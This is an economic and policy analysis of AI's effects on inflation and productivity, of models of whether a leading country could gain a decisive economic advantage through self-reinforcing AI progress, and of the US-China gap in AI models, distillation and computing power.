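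*Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that Warsh told a conference in San Francisco on 16 November that AI might "supercharge idea generation" and keep growth well above its long-run average. He did not mention inflation. He acknowledged that AI could also cause widespread job losses, or a steep fall in share prices if investment in AI did not pay off.

The Federal Reserve, meanwhile, raised its main rate by a quarter of a point in September, to between 3.75 and 4%, and left it there in October. As of early December, investors expect further rises at the meeting on 8 and 9 December and in January.

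### Productivity and prices in late 2026

American inflation was well above the Federal Reserve's 2% target in October. Consumer prices had risen 3.8% in a year on the Fed's preferred measure, and 3.3% excluding food and energy, the fastest rise in three years (Xinhua, *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October*, 2026).

AI explains only part of this. The war with Iran and new tariffs have also pushed prices up, and petrol cost over 37% more than a year before. AI's effect is clearest in the prices of things data centres use. Computer prices rose by nearly 10% in the year to September, and electricity prices by 0.9% in October alone, according to The Korea Times' *US inflation runs hotter than expected* (2026). Smartphones, which use some of the same components, had their fastest monthly price rise on record.

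Services are not getting cheaper overall. Business Standard's *US inflation rises 0.4% in Oct* (2026) reports that the price of services other than energy and rents rose by 0.4% in October, or almost 5% a year if that pace continued. Air travel, streaming and most medical services became more expensive.

These figures are only a weak test of the argument that AI makes services cheaper. The price of an airline ticket mostly covers things AI cannot yet replace, and businesses buy much of the legal work and software that AI can help with, so consumer prices reflect savings on these only indirectly. A rise in petrol prices could also easily hide the saving, since AI lowered a household's costs by about 0.65% a year in the worked example.

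Productivity has grown at a good but not extraordinary pace. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American non-farm business rose at an annual rate of 3.6% and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures vary a lot, so the yearly one is more informative. It is close to the 2.2% average since late 2019 and higher than the 1.5% average from 2007 to 2019. AI can't explain the whole improvement, because the later period began three years before ChatGPT appeared.

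The figure will probably rise. The government later raised its estimate of third-quarter economic growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, mostly because consumers and companies had spent more than it first thought. But a change of that size in one quarter would add only about 0.25 percentage points to productivity growth over the year.

In the same data, hourly pay rose by about 4.5% over the year and productivity by 2.1%, so the labour cost of each unit of output rose by 2.4%. Productivity would have had to grow only slightly faster, by about 2.5%, to keep that increase to 2% with the same pay rises. This suggests that pay is not the main reason inflation is close to 4%.

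Workers have not received all of the gain so far. After inflation, hourly pay rose by 1.0% over the year, about half as much as productivity. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. These figures do not show that AI caused the fall, but the fall illustrates how higher productivity can raise profits before it lowers prices.

### Whether AI has already raised inflation

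In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation*, Abo-Zaid (2026) estimated that AI added about 0.2 percentage points a year to American inflation between 2007 and 2025, which would have made prices almost 4% higher by the end of the period. Abo-Zaid, an economist at the University of Maryland Baltimore County, combined figures on AI-related patents, investment, equipment and data centres into a quarterly index of AI activity. Abo-Zaid then measured how closely inflation moved with the index, after allowing for inflation's tendency to persist and some other common influences, and counted the part that moved with the index as AI's contribution.

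This method finds a correlation, which is much weaker than showing what inflation would have been without AI. Inflation and AI investment were both low for most of the 2010s and much higher in the 2020s, when the pandemic and an energy crisis also raised prices. If the controls miss some of those effects, the estimated effect of AI will include them. Causation may also run the other way, since a booming economy raises both prices and investment. There was very little modern AI in 2007, so the early part of the index probably reflects computing in general.

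The result also depends on what goes into the index. The estimate rises to nearly 1 point a year with a measure of the services that AI equipment provides, but there is no clear effect with patents alone. One would expect this pattern if building AI raises prices and inventing it does not, but it also fits the simpler explanation that investment of any kind tends to rise with inflation.

Abo-Zaid's comparison of industries is more convincing. Abo-Zaid found that producers' prices rose faster after late 2022, when generative AI took off, in industries whose workers do more analysis and reasoning. The difference was about three-quarters of a point to one point a year. Because every industry faced the same interest rates and much the same general inflation, the comparison rules out some other explanations. However, it classifies industries by the kind of work they do, not by how much AI they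 use. Industries that employ many analysts may have raised prices for other reasons, such as pay catching up after the pandemic. A European study by Borowski and colleagues, which Abo-Zaid cites, measured AI use directly and found that industries using more AI had lower producer-price inflation.

Abo-Zaid also projects that AI could raise long-run inflation by 1 percentage point or more over the next ten years. That would require the Federal Reserve to let inflation settle at about 3% instead of 2%. If it kept to its 2% target, the same pressure would mostly raise interest rates, which would make new data centres more expensive to finance.

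## Whether a leading economy would pull away or be caught

Faster growth at home changes a country's standing abroad only if other countries grow more slowly. A follower might copy the leader's AI and catch up. Or the leader might use its extra income to grow faster still, until its rivals' economies were tiny by comparison. It could then gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone.

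### How one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson describes the simplest version of this process in the Forethought article on outgrowing the world. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio between their outputs stays the same. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and it still would be after a century of equal growth.

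Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all human work. As in the models that predict explosive growth, a country's growth rate would then rise as its economy got bigger. He illustrates this with an equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's starting output and t is the number of years that have passed. Under this equation, a country's growth rate at any moment is its output multiplied by a constant, k, so a country twice as large has twice the growth rate. If k is 0.01, a leader that starts with an output of 2 initially grows by 2% a year, while a follower that starts with an output of 1 grows by 1%.

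| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 20 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 98% |

The equation stops making sense in year 50, when the leader's output would become infinite. Most of the gap opens very late. After 20 years the ratio has risen only from 2 to 2.7, so the follower's government might see little reason for alarm.

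Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to make up almost all of the world economy. He finds it plausible that output could double in weeks with the best possible technology. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

The equation treats each country as isolated, but countries that trade with one another grow more like a single large economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it isolated itself, the other countries could trade among themselves, and with 75% of world output they would outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to pull away.

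The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States might do so alone, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take America to about 70%. Multiplying America's 25% share by eight would give 200% of world output, so the 70% figure makes sense only if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3. Britain is also a weak precedent, because its share started small enough to multiply by eight and never reached half of world output.

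A leader that cut itself off would also lose things it can't make, such as advanced computer chips, which no country can produce without foreign machines and materials. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would keep that share, and if its economy doubled every year, it would make up the loss in about 19 months.

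This works only if everyone loses equally. Suppose the leader starts with 60 of every 100 units and falls to 20, while the other countries keep trading with one another and fall only from 40 to 30. The leader's share would drop to 40%, and by Davidson's equation its rivals would then outgrow it. He suggests that the leader could avoid such a shock by separating its economy gradually, or by using the threat of leaving to negotiate trade terms under which it still pulled ahead.

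### Copying, and the fear of being next

Davidson is least sure how to answer the objection that followers could copy the leader. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt technology already invented elsewhere. He expects copying to be hard to prevent after AGI too. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time per problem. Even that graph made similar models much easier for others to build. A rival that obtains a chip or a robot can take it apart. Kokotajlo's reply that spying and copying may not speed up as much as AI research does also applies here.

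Most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers are outside the United States. American AI could design a better robot, but a German company might build it, using German workers and existing machines. The robots would then be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. American AI developers would compete to supply the German company, and if they competed hard enough, it might keep most of the gains.

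Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to block the spread of technology. The American government would have to ban many profitable sales, including sales to other democracies if it wanted to outgrow them too, and many Americans would object. He can imagine a small group doing this after a coup, with obedient AI running the government. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would work together to outgrow authoritarian countries.

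Such a coalition might worry about the precedent. If 51 people out of 100 joined forces and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop a single country, whose government could prevent part of it from breaking away, or a bloc that shared an ideology. But it could matter to a coalition led by the United States, because once China was far behind, the United States could, under the same growth equation, leave Germany or Japan behind next.

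Davidson calls all of this speculative and is unsure whether copying would keep an American-led bloc below 90% of world output. He adds that a leader could make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Other countries could eventually copy the leader's technology, but the leader would still own most of the solar system.

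Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. If it acquired $1 trillion of machines and factories that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If they doubled every year, as he expects soon after AGI, it would have only about $1.7 trillion after the same nine months. He therefore thinks this outcome is unlikely, though he now considers it more plausible if AI first improves its own software very quickly.

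### RAND's model

In Davidson's equation, a larger economy always grows faster. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a model for RAND in which a lead can also fade, and looked for the conditions under which it grows. The model compares a leading bloc with a following one and tracks four gaps between them:

- Δx, the technology gap: how good each bloc's AI and production methods are
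- Δz, the deployment gap: how much labour each bloc gets by putting AI to work
- Δh, the hardware gap: how many chips, data centres and power stations each has for running AI
- Δκ, the capital gap: how much other equipment and building stock each has per person

The income gap, Δy, is:

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

Here α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. Every gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of 0 means the blocs are equal and a gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much.

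Suppose the leader's technology is 1.5 times as good and AI gives it 1.2 times as much labour per person, making it 1.8 times as productive (1.5 × 1.2). If both blocs have the same amount of other capital, the leader's income is about 1.5 times the follower's. Once the leader has built the extra factories and offices that its higher productivity justifies, its income is 1.8 times the follower's. The formula leaves out hardware, but a bloc's chips limit how much AI it can run.

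Once the initial head start has ended, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the technology and deployment gaps change each year as follows:

Change in Δx = λxΔx + βΔz

Change in Δz = ρΔx + λzΔz

λx and λz describe how each gap would change by itself. Each is negative if the follower's copying shrinks that gap. A positive λx means the leader's better AI helps it improve faster than the follower can copy. β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI widely, and ρ measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use.

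A lead can grow even when λx and λz are both negative. If hospitals and companies use the leader's AI more, its developers learn more from that use and improve the AI, and more customers then adopt it. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. The lead grows if this loop is stronger than the copying that wears it down:

βρ > λxλz

Two of Sytsma's illustrative cases show the difference:

| | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
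|---|---|---|
| λx and λz | −0.25 each | −0.20 each |
| β | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| ρ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| βρ | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| λxλz | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| What happens to the lead | It fades | It grows |

Suppose the technology and deployment gaps are both 0.10, so the leader is about 10% ahead in each. In the scaling-wall case, copying reduces the technology gap at a rate of 0.025 a year and learning adds only 0.005. In the flywheel case, copying subtracts 0.02 a year, but learning adds 0.09.

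When hardware is scarce, the leader cannot expand its use of AI until it has more chips. Whether its lead grows then depends partly on how much of its extra income it spends on them. If capital adjusts quickly, the lead grows when βμ > λx(λh + μ). Here μ measures how strongly extra income speeds up the building of hardware, and λh is usually negative because hardware leads also tend to fade.

Hardware scarcity can determine whether the lead grows or shrinks. In a case Sytsma calls the "stable gap", βρ is 0.08 and λxλz is 0.0225, so the lead would grow if hardware were plentiful. When hardware is scarce, the other condition applies. Its two sides are 0.01 and 0.015, so the lead shrinks. The flywheel case meets both conditions for a growing lead because the leader earns enough to keep buying more hardware than its rival.

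A shortage of finance for ordinary factories and offices has a weaker effect. As long as AI hardware is plentiful, this shortage only delays the income gap and cannot stop a lead in AI from growing.

### What 4,000 simulations found

Nobody knows the values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The simulations covered eight scenarios, which combined a head start of three, six, 12 or 24 months with capital that adjusted quickly or slowly. Sytsma counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the blocs started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to get that far ahead.

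| Head start | Capital adjusts | Lead fades | Lead grows, below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Quickly | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slowly | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Quickly | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20% | 21% | 58% |

The lead faded in about a fifth of the simulations, regardless of how long the head start was. A longer head start mainly made large gaps more common. The gap reached 100-fold in 39 to 62% of runs, depending on the scenario.

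Across all eight scenarios, 2,024 runs reached a 100-fold gap. In 96% of them, AI progress reinforced itself (λx was positive). In 80 of the rest, the leader reached that gap by reinvesting its income in hardware. The development flywheel alone produced the gap in only two runs, mainly because deployment tended to grow until hardware ran short.

Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, reports that a 100-fold gap took a median of about ten years to emerge with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

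### How much depends on one assumption

These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, above all the range for λx, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made about 62% of the draws positive. A positive λx means that AI progress is self-reinforcing, so most simulations included it by assumption.

Roughly 2,500 runs had a positive λx, and 1,942 of them (78%) reached a 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 other runs did (about 5%). If only a tenth of the runs had assumed self-reinforcement, and nothing else had changed, about 13% of all runs would have reached a 100-fold gap instead of 51%. The model is therefore much more useful for working out what would follow from self-reinforcing progress than for estimating how likely such progress is.

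The lower end of the range has some support in data on how fast research loses its value, typically about 15% a year. The upper end comes from a calculation. Software progress has recently been equivalent to doubling a developer's computing power every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes this progress four times as fast, that half of it matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting gap after others have copied what they can:

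0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

Sytsma rounds this down to 0.5. The "quarter" and the "half" are assumptions chosen for simplicity, although the "half" has some support from research attributing about half of recent AI progress to better algorithms. If only an eighth of the speed-up lasted, the top of the range would be about 0.26.

Some of the head starts are also very large. In the most extreme 24-month case, the leader's technology and deployment each become more than seven times the follower's before copying or feedback has any effect. If capital adjusts quickly, the leader's income is then about 55 times the follower's, and feedback has to increase that ratio by less than a factor of two for it to reach 100.

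Sytsma's definition of a decisive economic advantage also includes leads that grow very slowly. In the runs where the lead was growing but stayed below 100-fold, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only 1.3 times the follower's. The leader would have grown about 1.3 percentage points a year faster, a common gap between real countries. The lead might become overwhelming much later, but the follower would have decades to respond.

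The model also assumes that each bloc catches up at a rate that is a fixed proportion of the gap. But copying might get easier as the gap widens, because the follower would have more to copy. Sytsma notes that many leads would then level off at a very large size instead of growing without limit.

Other omissions are harder to correct. The model leaves out alliances, third countries and trade in goods and services between the blocs, though Davidson's first objection was about trade. It assumes that AI can replace people completely and that its owners always control it. It also leaves out military power, so a 100-fold income gap would not by itself show that the leader could dominate the follower. The gap would still be a huge material advantage, because a leader that spent 10% of its income on AI hardware would spend as much in one year as the follower's economy produced in ten years.

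### Whether the follower could stop the leader

Sytsma also tested packages of measures a follower could take once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains, so the leader improves its AI and builds hardware more slowly. "Ecosystem containment" tries to stop other countries from using the leader's AI, for example through technical standards and rules on what governments may buy. The table shows how often each package prevented a 100-fold gap within 20 years in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

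| Package | Strength | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Denial worked well against a leader that relied on reinvesting its income, because it weakened several parts of the reinvestment loop at once. Even the strong version of denial usually failed against a leader whose progress was self-reinforcing. In the runs where it did not prevent the 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by only 1.3 years on average.

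That failure is partly due to how Sytsma defined the package, in which strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06. In the middle of the positive range, λx would fall from 0.25 to 0.19, and a technology gap growing by itself would double in about 3.6 years instead of 2.8. Controls that halved λx would presumably do much better. The high success rates without self-reinforcement also come from only about 80 runs.

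Acting earlier helped in most cases. When the leader's progress was self-reinforcing, a follower that began strong denial early prevented a 100-fold gap about a quarter of the time. Sytsma concludes that early, weak action beats late, strong action. But strong denial against a leader without self-reinforcing progress worked about equally well over a range of early starting points.

It is also unclear how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income would impose such controls. If the United States were ahead, China would have to deny it chips and materials. China could restrict rare earths, but it has much less control over advanced chips than the United States and its allies do. The model assumes that the follower can carry out the whole package and that the leader does not retaliate.

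### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The most important empirical question is therefore whether λx is positive. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on this in July 2025, where opinion was divided. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes some observers who saw signs of a coming acceleration and others who regarded AI as one more software tool for researchers.

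AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% a year later and 75% in 2026, according to company figures in The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. One complicated code migration took a sixth of the time such work had taken a year earlier. If writing code were the only limit on research, progress should have become much faster.

In October, however, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. AI was automating parts of the work, but people were still involved. A Russian article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), gives the fullest account of the figures. Google DeepMind surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists and tracked its Gemini models on an index of 92 tests. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April,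 compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

Even if that difference were real, it would be a speed-up of about 30%, much less than the fourfold speed-up behind Sytsma's upper limit. Sytsma's formula would then give a λx of about 0.05, at which a technology gap would take 14 years to double by itself. The comparison is rough because a test index is a poor measure of software progress. The formula also assumes that only the leader gets the speed-up. If rival developers have AI that is almost as good, they get much of the benefit too, and the gap need not grow.

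According to the same report, Google DeepMind's AI agents handled 7.5% of code changes entirely by themselves in April and 11.9% in September, so about 88% still needed human work. If the agents' share kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it would take more than eight years to reach 100%, but if it kept growing by the same proportion, it would take about two.

At the end of November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more optimistic. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The Hong Kong site unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that he gave no figure for the effect.

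His statement may not contradict the October report. AI might do much of the work without speeding up progress overall, if each improvement now takes more work than the last or if researchers are waiting for computing time. The effect might also have grown since September. But an interview remark that gives no figure is weaker evidence than an index, especially when the speaker has new models to promote.

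Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was more cautious than Kavukcuoglu about recursive self-improvement (RSI). "We are pretty far from the end state of RSI," he said in October, in an interview covered in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*. He described AI agents and researchers building models together. The company's co-founder Sergey Brin, by contrast, said Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

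Other laboratories have made stronger claims but published less evidence for estimating λx. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol "autonomously post-trained" a smaller model, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race*. Post-training is the later stage of training that makes a raw model useful for particular kinds of work. This shows that AI can do an important part of development, but not whether OpenAI's next leading model arrived any sooner. Anthropic said its Claude models were already helping to build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Amodei's statement that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since the summer is the most direct claim of an acceleration, but it is a judgement from inside one company.

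*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, examines whether full automation would lead to runaway progress. Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On a simple reading, each improvement in AI now leads to a further improvement only a tenth to a fifth as large. Together, these further improvements would add 11 to 25% to the original gain and then die out. Naam acknowledges that the data are poor and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

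Even if Naam is right, λx could be positive. A leader pulls away from a follower if it gains more from its better AI than the follower gains by copying, and this does not require runaway progress. A weak loop might be enough if the leader kept its methods secret.

The evidence on hardware is clearer. Pichai said that Google and other companies were short of computing power because their 2026 capacity reflected decisions made in 2024, when AI was much less capable. Google was giving up some cloud revenue to keep enough chips for its own research. Its parent company, Alphabet, expects to spend about $205 billion in 2026, mainly on AI infrastructure (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). This resembles Sytsma's scarce-hardware case, in which a rich leader tries to turn income into more computing power. In the simulations, this reinvestment rarely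 produced a 100-fold gap unless AI progress was also reinforcing itself.

Forecasts for the next year differ sharply. Most of the researchers the consultancy Gladstone AI interviewed for an October report, including some at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, expected recursive self-improvement to emerge within three to 12 months. The forecasting company FutureSearch saw only about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one of its own alert thresholds for automated AI research before the end of 2027. If the researchers are right, Google DeepMind's index should be rising clearly faster by late 2027.

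## How quickly rivals are getting and using advanced AI

China's AI models have so far stayed close to America's, though they should be falling further behind if America's lead were reinforcing itself. They do about as well on tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cited in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Yet the United States has about 16 times China's computing power for AI. The gap in how much each economy uses AI is the hardest to measure, and the available figures conflict.

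### How far behind China's models are

In the best-known comparison, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. The data come from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, and the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464.

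A percentage of a chess-style rating means very little, because the scale could start anywhere. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, the same 39-point gap would be 8.4%. A 39-point gap means that voters would choose the American model about 56% of the time. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, reports that the gap in October was around 3%, "the lowest on record", but on Arena it had been only 0.4% in February 2025.

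Estimates in months are easier to interpret. They measure how long ago the best American model was only as good as the best Chinese model is now. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made one in April for DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested. CAISI estimated each model's ability and each test task's difficulty together. DeepSeek's model had about the same estimated ability as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old.

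Models that seem almost equally good at everyday questions differ more on hard tasks. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. Claude Opus 4.6, the top model in Stanford HAI's comparison, was 199 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so DeepSeek's model would solve about a quarter of the tasks that Opus 4.6 had an even chance of solving. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead, so DeepSeek's model would solve about 7% of the tasks that GPT-5.5 had an even chance of solving.

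DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only about two months. On a public science exam, its model scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. But CAISI has a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, and developers can't tune a model to its questions because they have never seen them. On that test, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters secret. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies the same approach to hacking and computer security. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compared models by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by the time a human expert would need. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, describes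 the result and notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models.

| Estimate | Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | Chinese and American | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | Chinese and American | 6.5 months |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | Open-weight and closed | 4 months on average |
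| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed | 4.4 months |
| Barry, late 2026 | Open-weight and closed, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

The table shows open-weight models less far behind than Chinese models in general, even though most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. This suggests that the measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests and dates. The gap also changes sharply whenever either country releases a strong model.

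Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, is much closer to the best American models on some tests than on others. In Moonshot's own published results, it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 tests (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Government testers found a much larger gap in cyberattack ability (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026), which matters because the case for a decisive advantage depends heavily on cyberattacks. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. On another test with 41 software flaws, the best American models managed to run any code they liked in about 20 cases, and K3 never did. K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, but nobody was defending the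 network.

### How AI spreads from one country to another

Chinese developers publish many of their best models and methods. Anyone can, for example, study DeepSeek's technique for training models to reason or download K3. As a result, AI now spreads from China to America as well as the reverse. Airbnb, DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase all run Chinese models on local servers, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). This spread may slow, because some Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models closed to earn more from them.

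Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can happen on a large scale. Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. The practice is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

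People disagree about how much of China's AI progress distillation explains. In November, Reuters quoted an American official who said Washington considered it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's gains and credits changes to the model's design.

The Institute for Progress estimates that China, with a sixteenth of America's computing power, should be about 13 months behind, and that distillation closes roughly half of that gap. This would help Chinese developers as much as having four times as many chips. But half of 13 months is 6.5, which is the entire difference between the expected gap and the actual one. The estimate therefore attributes none of the difference to good engineering, although 80,000 Hours also praises DeepSeek for getting more out of fewer chips. Distillation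 probably closes less than half of the expected gap.

Distillation also helps more with some stages of development than others. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects measures against distillation to slow the updates that Chinese developers release between major models. The first stage of training, which gives a new model its basic abilities, depends more on computing power.

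Theft is impossible to measure from public data, because successful thieves have no reason to announce it and victims might never notice. The movement of staff is easier to follow. Moonshot's chief executive and Tencent's chief AI scientist both returned to China from the United States. But of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. Still, a single researcher can bring back knowledge of a valuable method, so the few who return may matter more than their share of the total suggests.

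### Computing power

If two countries had equally good models but one had 16 times as much computing power, that country could run 16 times as many copies. This advantage would not show up in the models' test scores, which could be nearly the same.

The size of the American lead depends on the measure. The first two rows below use figures from JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), and the others use estimates that 80,000 Hours reports.

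| Measure | American lead over China |
|---|---|
| Data-centre capacity (53.7 and 31.9 gigawatts) | 1.7 times |
| Companies' spending on AI in 2025 ($490 billion and $98 billion) | 5 times |
| Computing power for AI | About 16 times |
| Output of new AI computing power | About 50 times |

Data-centre capacity measures how much electricity the buildings can use, so it includes ordinary servers and doesn't reflect how good the chips are. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that power can't make up for a lack of chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest for AI, but it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

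American export controls have badly slowed China's own chip industry. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and since 2019 the Dutch and American governments have blocked their sale to China. Since December 2024, the United States has also banned sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. A Chinese company, CXMT, has started making an older generation of this memory, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Huawei produces about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, and Somala and Bye (2026) think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030 (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*).

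The controls have been much less successful at keeping American chips away from Chinese developers. In 2026, Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fell just below the limits in the export rules and used them for AI. Others smuggled chips or rented them abroad. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia to train a model on about 300 rented servers. They carried the data in suitcases full of hard drives because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

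In January 2026, the United States relaxed its policy on the H200, one of Nvidia's better chips, and began considering applications to export it to China under several conditions. As ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* explains, exporters had to show that American buyers would not lose out, and Chinese customers had to let an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips. But the Chinese government in effect blocked the imports because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. The change therefore helped Chinese developers less than its critics feared or Nvidia hoped. Many H200s are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, and China could still let them in.

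By contrast, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on rented chips on 16 November. Suppliers now need a licence to provide chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's computing power, and a third of what it can use to train its best models. The uncertainty is large, since ChinaTalk's April estimate was more than a third of the total.

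The Institute for Progress's figures give a rough estimate of how much the rule might matter. If a sixteenfold lead, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. Losing a fifth of its computing power would then put China about one more month behind, and losing a third about two. ChinaTalk's six months is a lead in computing power, not in models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a total gap of up to nine months, which is close to this estimate.

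Some companies would lose far more than the average. If Moonshot lost all its computing power abroad, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year, according to a person familiar with its operations cited by VOA. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, has already missed the planned November release of its GLM-5.5 model. DeepSeek is less exposed because it has been training its next major model on Huawei chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If the training succeeds, it will show that Chinese chips can train a leading model, but not that China can make enough of them.

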